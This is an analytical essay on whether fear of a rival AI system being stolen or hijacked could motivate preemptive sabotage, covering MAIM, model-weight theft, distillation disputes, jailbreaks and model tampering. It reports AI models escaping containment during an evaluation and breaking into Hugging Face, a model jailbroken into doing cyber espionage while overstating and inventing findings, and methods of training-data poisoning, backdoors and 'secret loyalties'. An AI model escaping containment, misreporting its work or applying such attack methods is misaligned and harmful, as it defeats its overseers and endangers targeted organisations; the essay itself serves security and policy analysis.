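# Theft or hijacking of a rival's acceptable AI system as a reason for preemptive attack

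## A rival that is acceptable today and an AI system that can change hands

A government, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may accept a rival's powerful AI system but fear what would happen if someone else took control of it. That fear could motivate an attack. For example, a government might sabotage the system to keep it from a thief, a hacker or a usurper, even though the rival itself has threatened nobody. The subject involves both research on protecting AI systems and the theory of why states attack one another early, but few writers have connected the two.

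In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, a model that writes and runs software largely on its own, into spying on roughly thirty organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that host no leading AI developer, this was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory. Anthropic did not intend to harm those organisations. The government of a country where some of them operate might buy Anthropic's products and consider the company careful, but the tool that harmed its citizens would still have come from Anthropic.

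An espionage campaign of that size is a poor reason to attack a datacenter. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats the exposure as mostly a future risk, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The case for an attack is stronger if the AI system involved can do much more, such as help design a pathogen or disable a power grid, and if the worried government has the means to destroy it.

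### Who the parties are, and how a system reaches the wrong one

The *holder* is the rival that builds and runs the system, which in the 2025 case is Anthropic. The *observer* is the state, company or AI agent that accepts the holder's control of the system today but fears a compromise. The *third party* is any foreign state, criminal or terrorist group, or faction inside the holder's own company or government that might gain the system and use it against the observer. A *compromise* is any event that gives a third party use or control of the system. A *strike* is any act by the observer that disables the system without the holder's consent, from covert sabotage to bombing.

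An observer may accept a rival's AI system without trusting the rival, because it thinks the rival has too much to lose. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues along these lines in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people, would not let one nuclear power safely invade or disarm another. He expects the bigger effect on physical security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction. An observer who agrees with Fearon could accept AGI in the hands of the US or Chinese government but dread a sect getting hold of it. Fearon also gives reasons to be less afraid. Making and delivering a chemical or biological agent on an industrial scale is hard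 even for people who know the recipe, and states may share an interest in containing such capabilities, which is a reason for cooperation at least as much as for sabotage.

Control of an AI model depends heavily on who has its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can watch what customers do and cut them off. Anthropic did so after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers lose this power with open-weight models, which they publish for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that users can bypass the safeguards on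 such models and called the safeguards "effectively meaningless". Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open model.

A third party can get the system in three ways:

- *Theft* means copying the weights to machines that the third party controls, while the holder keeps its own copy.
- In an *in-place takeover*, an outsider uses or controls the system while it still runs on the holder's machines, by way of stolen access, tampering or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), and the 2025 espionage campaign belongs here.
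- *Inside seizure* is capture by people who already have authority or access within the holder's company or state.

Even the leading AI developers may be vulnerable to capable thieves. Daily Sabah relayed a Financial Times report in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* that put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale. RAND, an American research organisation, devised the scale to rate developers by how capable an attacker they can stop from stealing their model weights. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it.

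### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive attack responds to a danger that the attacker judges imminent, while a preventive attack responds to one it expects later. The textbook case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventive attack for Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes the two by the attacker's purpose, which is to strike before the adversary does in preemption and to fight sooner rather than later in prevention. He adds that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

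By this test, nearly every strike on a holder would be preventive. Before the observer is harmed, a third party has to want the system, get past the holder's defences, find the computing power or keep the access to run it, and then choose the observer as its target. Usually, none of this has started. Mueller defines preventive attacks as actions that weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, or remove a threat, by armed force or related means such as cyberattacks. A strike on a holder would be an odd kind of prevention because the observer would be attacking one party over what it expects another to do.

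The strike becomes preemptive once a compromise is under way, for example when intruders are copying the weights out of the datacenter or a mutinous army unit has surrounded it. A theft may be over quickly, and an outside observer could easily miss it. Once it is over, attacking the holder can't destroy the thief's copy. An observer that takes the danger seriously therefore has a motive to strike early, when its evidence is weakest and its legal position is worst.

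Governments have blurred the line between preemption and prevention before, in a case that also involved a third party who might acquire weapons from a state. *Striking first* (Mueller, 2006) examines American strategy after the attacks of September 2001, when US leaders focused more on terrorists and on the states from which they might acquire weapons of mass destruction. The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but critics replied that much of it was prevention. Writers on AI also use "preemption" loosely. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the sabotage of AI projects as preemption and likens it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, although much of both would count as prevention on Mueller's definition.

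### Why the holder's promise does not settle the matter

When a state fears what a rival will do with a new weapon, the usual remedy is an assurance, such as a pledge of restraint or a treaty with inspectors. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make the status quo look better than an attack. The common objection is that the rival may lie, or change its mind once it is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this objection about superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks), writing that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Political scientists call this doubt about whether the holder's word can be trusted a commitment problem.

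Suppose, though, that the holder means its pledge, the observer knows this, and inspectors confirm that the holder has never used the system against anyone. Trusting the holder still does not protect the observer from others who might acquire the system. A thief who copies the weights next year would not be bound by the pledge, and a general who seizes the datacenter in a coup may repudiate it.

The holder can also promise to guard the system well. Keeping that promise depends on competence, though, and a developer may sincerely believe its network is secure when intruders are already inside. A separate and harder question is whether proof of security, or outside help with it, could reassure a rival when a pledge of restraint cannot.

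The AI's alignment, meaning that it reliably does what its developers or operators intend, doesn't help much either. Good safeguards give some protection against a hijacker who can only type instructions to the model, but far less against a thief who has the weights and can retrain the model until the safeguards are gone. The thief then has a capable system that follows orders, which could be worse for the observer than an erratic one.

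### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects mostly leaves out theft. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) made it in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter such bids. They think the major AI powers are already in this position.

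The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents two main reasons why rivals would resort to sabotage as a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it, which could endanger every state, including the builder. Rivals have reason to interfere in both cases, so they don't need to know beforehand which one they face.

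Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means of interference as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what a rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the weights or training data, or degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling system or the power plant that feeds it. The next rung is physical attacks on datacenters, which they think will probably be unnecessary, and the last is wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that capable states could climb this ladder today, because the largest datacenters are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a determined power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

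MAIM also needs states to agree roughly on what provokes an attack. The clearest trigger named in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. The paper also calls for states to talk, signal before they escalate, and accept some verification. It cautions that if a developer hardens its project too heavily, rivals may think it is preparing a bid for dominance.

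In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals. Everyone can see a nuclear launch, but AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, so it is unclear which step should trigger an attack. The attack might fail, since the victim can rebuild datacenters and move training elsewhere. It might also provoke terrible retaliation, as the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation, when it works by disrupting projects and can do so even if nobody can identify the attacker. This is a fair answer on attribution, but it does less to address escalation, because a victim that merely suspects the right culprit may still retaliate.

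MAIM has a further gap for an observer who fears theft, because deterrence works by influencing choices. The threat of sabotage can persuade a state not to start an intelligence recursion, but no state chooses to have its model stolen. The threat could at most make the holder take more care, and if the holder is already doing what it can, MAIM offers the observer only the sabotage itself. The threat may be weak even where a state does have a choice. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that halting its own AI development would harm a state essentially as much as having the programme sabotaged.

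*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Like any other pledge, restraint and assurance between great powers do not bind a thief. Resilience is more promising, because an observer that can withstand an attack has less to fear from whoever launches it.

### Capture as a further reason for sabotage

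MAIM's two reasons for attack both start from the holder's own project: the holder dominates its rivals, or its AI escapes its control. Capture requires neither, because a holder that has no wish to dominate anyone and has its AI well under control could still lose that control to someone else.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang touch on this when they say that MAIM depends on dangerous capabilities staying with rational actors. A terrorist group that runs a stolen copy on rented machines has much less to lose from sabotage than a state with cities and datacenters, and its enemies may not know where to find it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with such groups under nonproliferation, which they treat separately from deterrence. In the Center for AI Safety's summary, developers should guard model weights like classified intelligence, and governments should track advanced chips and stop smugglers.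 That leaves the holder to protect its own system. An observer that sees the holder doing this badly, and is ready to sabotage the system, might decide to do so, but this is an inference from the paper's argument.

Very little published work addresses this trigger directly. Writing on AI conflict often discusses theft, but usually with the rival as the thief. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, suggests that America's adversaries might steal the weights instead of attacking, and that military intervention becomes more likely if espionage fails. Wildeford and Delaney list theft among the reasons no country might gain a commanding lead, since China could stay competitive with a stolen model. On both accounts, theft somewhat reduces the pressure on rivals to attack. It increases that pressure only when a third state fears the thief more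 than the victim.

Studies of preventive attack have a similar gap. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to their rivals. Mueller, too, concentrates on a state that wants to halt a rival's progress. He suggests that one reason Chinese leaders might not bother to attack is that they might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by a private American laboratory. But the same doubt could give them a reason to attack, because a system that Washington cannot control might come under someone else's control.

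Policy proposals from the holder's side do not distinguish between the thief and the observer either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, against states that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure, and describes the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. Under such a policy, an observer that sabotaged an American datacenter to keep the model from a thief would face the same list of penalties as the thief.

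## Theft of the model weights

To steal a copy of a rival's AI system, a thief has to get into the holder's network, reach the weights, move them out, and find machines to run them on. The attempt can fail at any stage. The moment the copy leaves the network matters most to an observer considering a strike on the holder.

Much of the later analysis starts from the catalogue of attack routes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret. It then scored how well five grades of attacker, sorted by resources and skill, could carry out each route. The scores are rounded averages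 of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They roughly indicate which attackers could manage a given kind of theft, but not how likely anyone is to try it on a particular company.

### From break-in to copy

Intruders often get in with stolen credentials or through a supplier. Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs AI models for other companies, was breached both ways in October 2026. Someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Later that month, intruders came in through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). A developer that guards its own network well can still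 lose a model if it or a customer keeps a copy with a less secure company.

An intruder who gets into a developer's network may still have difficulty reaching the weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because it thinks a developer can protect them more easily than its other secrets. Many programs use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that answer queries and resist copying. The model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is harder to protect because many engineers know it and any of them could reveal it from memory. However, a developer that sells access to its model over the internet has to keep the model online and cannot isolate it completely.

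Two of the ten measures that experts ranked most important in *AI Security Priorities* would help against an intruder who is already inside. One is confidential computing, in which hardware shields the weights even while the model runs, and the other is a tamper-resistant module for storing them. The same experts ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage by states first, which suggests that they did not expect engineering alone to stop a determined state.

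Moving the weights out is hard because of their size. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes of storage, and expected them to grow. Copying that much data is easier to notice or block. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about nine days at a hundredth of that speed, so a developer that limits outgoing traffic gains time to catch the thief. But nine days is still little time for a foreign government to learn of the theft, become convinced that its source is right and order an attack.

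### What the thief still needs

To use stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), or under seven dollars per million words. This figure presumably assumes that the machines are kept busy. The reported training costs were much higher, at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even to produce one word, a thief needs enough linked chips to hold the whole model.

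*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. This is a slight overstatement because, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, weights reveal the architecture but little about the research that went into the model. A thief could use the stolen model but may struggle to build its successor. However, a model trained on its developer's internal documents could give away some of the methods, and a thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken other secrets too.

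The thief also needs engineers to run the model efficiently and to retrain it until the safeguards are gone. Companies routinely download and run open-weight models, so a competent team might need days or weeks to do this, though this is a guess. How scarce chips, engineers and time are depends on the thief.

A major state is best placed to use stolen weights because it has the engineers. If it lacks anything, it is chips. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state short of chips has a strong reason to steal a trained model.

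Even so, a shortage of chips would limit what the state could do with the stolen model. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which could let a lagging country leap ahead. But such research takes a lot of computing power. In July 2026 Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total, so even with a stolen copy DeepSeek could have run only about an eighth of that operation.

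The next possible thief is a smaller state, or a large one with few AI chips. Banerjee's example is Russia, which lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price and so could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. But it would not need many chips to use the model for surveillance, hacking or weapons research. A state that cannot steal a model might buy one from a thief. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that stolen weights would be worth much if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

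Criminal groups can rent chips, but they have easier ways to make money from AI. Greig reports that investigators traced the Fireworks intrusion discovered on 6 October to a well-known, financially motivated group. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, connects the intrusion with criminals' resale of stolen access to AI models. In that trade, the victim still hosts the model and pays for the computing. Criminals who obtained valuable weights would probably do better to sell them than to run them.

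A terrorist group ranks last because it probably lacks both the skill to steal from a well-defended developer and the engineers to get much out of the model. But it also needs the least computing power, since a single copy that answers questions about a pathogen could be enough, although making and delivering a biological weapon would still be hard. The group would most likely buy the weights from criminals or download a published copy. An observer that fears terrorists more than states should therefore worry about where stolen weights go next, because even a thief it could tolerate may not guard them carefully.

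### Theft compared with public release

Theft initially gives a model's weights only to the thief, whereas publication makes them available to everyone at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, finds the risks similar, except that stolen weights might come without any mitigations. A thief has less reason than a developer to add them, with no customers to lose and little fear of regulators. Closed models are also more capable on average than open ones, so a stolen model is likely to be more dangerous than a published one.

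Publication is still the wider danger for an observer who fears small groups, because such groups can then get the weights without stealing or buying them. But it is easier to deal with than theft. Everybody knows about it, so defenders can study the same model and fix the weaknesses it finds in their software, whereas a theft may stay secret for years. Publication is also the developer's choice, unlike theft, so an observer can argue, bargain or threaten beforehand.

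A thief could post the stolen weights online. Banerjee thinks that a state would avoid this because exposure of the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model, for example if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Hackers who believe that all AI should be open might publish the weights, but Banerjee doubts that such groups could break into a leading developer's systems.

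RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the weights are public. For the same reason, there would be little point in destroying the developer's copies.

### Why a strike cannot undo a theft

Stealing model weights gives the thief a new copy and leaves the owner's intact, whereas stealing a nuclear warhead leaves the owner with one fewer. Ordinary stocktaking therefore can't reveal the theft of weights, and the thief can make backups within hours and keep them in several countries.

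The case for striking the holder therefore depends on the theft not having happened yet, which the observer usually cannot know. If the observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the third party already has the weights, then even a perfectly executed attack has at most a 60 per cent chance of keeping this version of the system from the third party. Poor security at the holder makes a future theft more likely, which is a reason to strike, but it also makes it more likely that the weights have already been stolen, in which case the strike would achieve nothing.

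Striking the holder after a theft could leave the observer worse off. By assumption, the observer accepts the holder and fears the thief. If the observer destroys the holder's system, the thief may be the only one left with that capability, and the holder can no longer use its own copy to find and repair the weaknesses the thief is looking for. The observer would also have attacked the party with the most reason to help it find the stolen copy.

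After a first theft, an observer might still have one reason to attack the holder, which is to keep the thief from stealing the next version. The stolen copy stays roughly as capable as it was when it was taken, while the holder goes on to build better models with the same weak security. The strength of this reason depends on how much more harm the thief could do with the next version than with the stolen copy, and on whether the holder has learned from the theft. A holder that has just discovered a theft is likely to tighten its security, so the observer would do well to wait and see if it does.

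### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. It mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that its model had leaked.

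Several security failures in 2026 came close to the weights of AI models without clearly amounting to theft of a usable one:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The incident appears in an AI-written summary, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Source code for such a tool can help a competitor, but it is not the model.
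- In July, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed internal datasets and credentials among the things the intruder reached, and found no sign of tampering with public models. Transformer identified the intruders as OpenAI models that had broken out of containment during an internal evaluation.
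- In October came the intrusions at Fireworks. On 9 November the company disclosed that they had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal reported.

The Fireworks case is the closest to a theft of model weights. 林 writes that intruders gained unauthorised access to incomplete model weights, which does not show that anyone obtained a working model, and the models belonged to Fireworks' customers, not to a leading developer. Fireworks' first notice, in early October, reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. The company announced otherwise about a month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A foreign government would normally know less than the victim, so if it waits for clear evidence of a theft in progress, it may get that evidence weeks after the weights have been taken.

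The short public record is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because a spy agency that succeeded would keep quiet, and a company might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. Still, anyone who claims that a particular rival's model is about to be stolen has very few known cases to reason from.

### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when a rival opens thousands of accounts under false pretences to collect the answers.

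A distiller gets less than a thief and has to do more work. It needs its own model to improve and the chips to train it, whereas a thief needs only enough chips to run the stolen model. A distiller can also learn only from the outputs that the holder's system gives customers. If the system does not answer questions about how to make a pathogen, the distiller has no answers on that subject to train on, though general skill at scientific reasoning may still carry over. A distiller cannot copy an unreleased model without first breaking in.

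Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model fairly close to the best American ones. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models, according to a CyberScoop story cited by the security vendor Aviatrix. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, both called distillation "stealing" and that the administration was considering sanctions.

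On 10 September, American security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to the technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, far more than a person would type. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the replies as training data.

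Коммерсантъ's *Anthropic заявил об использовании Claude российскими и китайскими хакерами* reports more than 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot, over 13 million for MiniMax (another Chinese developer), and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These numbers seem to come from accusations that Anthropic made in February, months before K3 appeared.

None of this shows how much of K3 came from Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they count exchanges, which is a poor measure of how much ability passed from one model to the other. Transformer, which favours tighter controls on Chinese AI, concedes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's advanced abilities is due to distillation and how much to its developers' skill. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If so, Moonshot needed a large supply of computing power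 as well as distillation.

Officials who call distillation stealing may mislead other governments. A government could take the word to mean that a Chinese company holds Claude's weights, which nobody has claimed, and so overestimate the company's capability and underestimate Anthropic's security. Distillation itself may still worry that government because, as Transformer notes, Chinese developers have tended to publish their weights. Some of the ability of a closed American model could then pass into a Chinese one and from there to anyone with an internet connection, including groups that could never have stolen Claude's weights.

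Attacking Anthropic's datacenters would be a strange way to stop others from training models on its models' answers. It would cut off the supply of new answers, but models already trained on the old ones would keep working. Anthropic can also cut off that supply itself by finding and closing the accounts used to collect the answers.

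## Jailbreaks, stolen access and tampering

An outsider who takes over a rival's AI system without copying it still depends on the rival's machines. The rival can tighten the safeguards, close an account or switch the model off, none of which would stop a thief who has a copy. An observer that fears such a takeover can therefore ask the rival to end it, although the rival may not know it is happening.

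### Jailbreaks

Someone who jailbreaks a model is in effect a customer who gets more answers and work from it than the developer meant to sell, but no control over the machines that run it. How much a jailbreak unblocks varies widely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

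A jailbreak works until the developer notices and blocks it, often with a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens conversations for dangerous requests. The intruder can then look for another. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, so a holder can block each jailbreak it finds but can't promise there will be no more. An outside government may learn of a jailbreak from the developer or security researchers, or by being attacked. If the model is sold to the public, the government can also look for jailbreaks itself.

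The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much an intruder can do with a jailbroken model. Anthropic judges with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them. The operators persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, according to a shorter account by Anthropic, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

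However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The bans did not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams its lasting access to victims' networks, and a strike on Anthropic's datacenters would not have removed that access either. Misuse of Claude also continued after the bans. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, lists more than thirty of Anthropic's labels for suspect activity under the company's September 2026 misuse report.

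The public learned of GTG-1002 about two months after Anthropic did, though the company told the authorities and affected organisations earlier. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which can see only activity on its own service. A foreign government that suspected a larger operation would struggle to check.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to force two models from an American developer off the market. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

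Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic put Fable on public sale with strong safeguards and limited Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

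On 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

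The controls lasted 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June the government restored Mythos access for a set of American organisations, but Fable was still restricted, as Constantin (2026) noted in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable's refusals.

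Accounts differ more on the motive than on the dates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, but her view still carries some weight because she had read it.

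Albergotti (2026) gives a further reason in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An unnamed source told him that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how it might have gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks. He describes Mythos as the model launched in April, so the suspicion may have concerned an earlier version than the one in the order.

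Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* account that the administration had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

The jailbreak is the best-supported cause, since Sacks and Anthropic both name it. The story of Chinese access comes from a single source. But if officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic's control over who was using Mythos, that would help explain why a seemingly minor jailbreak led to such a drastic order.

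To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable can still find the flaws, because the filter only catches the request and sends it to an older model. This safeguard is enough only while Anthropic runs the filter.

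Both models were offline within five hours of the order, and nobody had damaged a machine. That speed might reassure a foreign government that fears a hijacking, but it can't issue such an order itself. It would have to persuade the holder or the holder's government, and either might think the danger slight.

### Stolen access

An intruder using someone else's login may reach a nonpublic version of the system, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. A customer's login lets the intruder use the model, while an engineer's might also let them weaken the safeguards or get near the weights, so the takeover could lead to the theft of the weights.

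In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected companies because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using it regularly since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

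The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Techyes, a minor news site, reports that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut the group off. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the intrusion from outside. The public learned of it because someone talked to a journalist. A spy agency might have kept the same access for much longer.

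Once the holder knows whose access the intruder is using, the holder can revoke that access in minutes. But skilled intruders often prepare other ways back in, and until the holder has found those too, neither it nor a worried government can be sure that the takeover has ended.

### Tampering with the model

A third party can also alter the model so that it partly serves someone else, even when its rightful owner is using it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes *model sabotage*, in which the attacker makes the model perform worse, from *model subversion*, in which the attacker trains the model to act rather like a sleeper agent and advance the attacker's interests.

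Sabotage by a third party gives an observer little reason to strike the holder, since it leaves the holder with a weaker system and the third party with no control over it. It is also one of the things that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to do to each other under MAIM. Subversion is the greater worry, and Banerjee and Aarne describe three grades of it:

- *Systematic ideological bias*: the model leans towards the attacker's politics in everything it writes. Testers can find this fairly easily by asking it many political questions.
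- *Basic backdoors*: the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on government software, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. This is already feasible, and tests that never include the trigger will miss it.
- *Sophisticated secret loyalties*: the model schemes for the attacker in all sorts of situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough for this but may be soon. A developer's own leaders could install such a loyalty too.

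Most of the evidence is about backdoors. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used as training data for its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. One person did this without breaking into anything. The harm was modest because DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could have trained the safeguards away.

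Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. If the developer's filters caught 99.9 per cent of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through, which would still be only about three millionths of the training data. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the result holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one tested.

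Better filters may not solve the problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. This attack targets the data that developers use to refine a model after its main training, which outsiders usually need inside help to reach. Anyone can post poisoned text on the internet, but they can't tell whether a developer will use it or what the model will learn from it.

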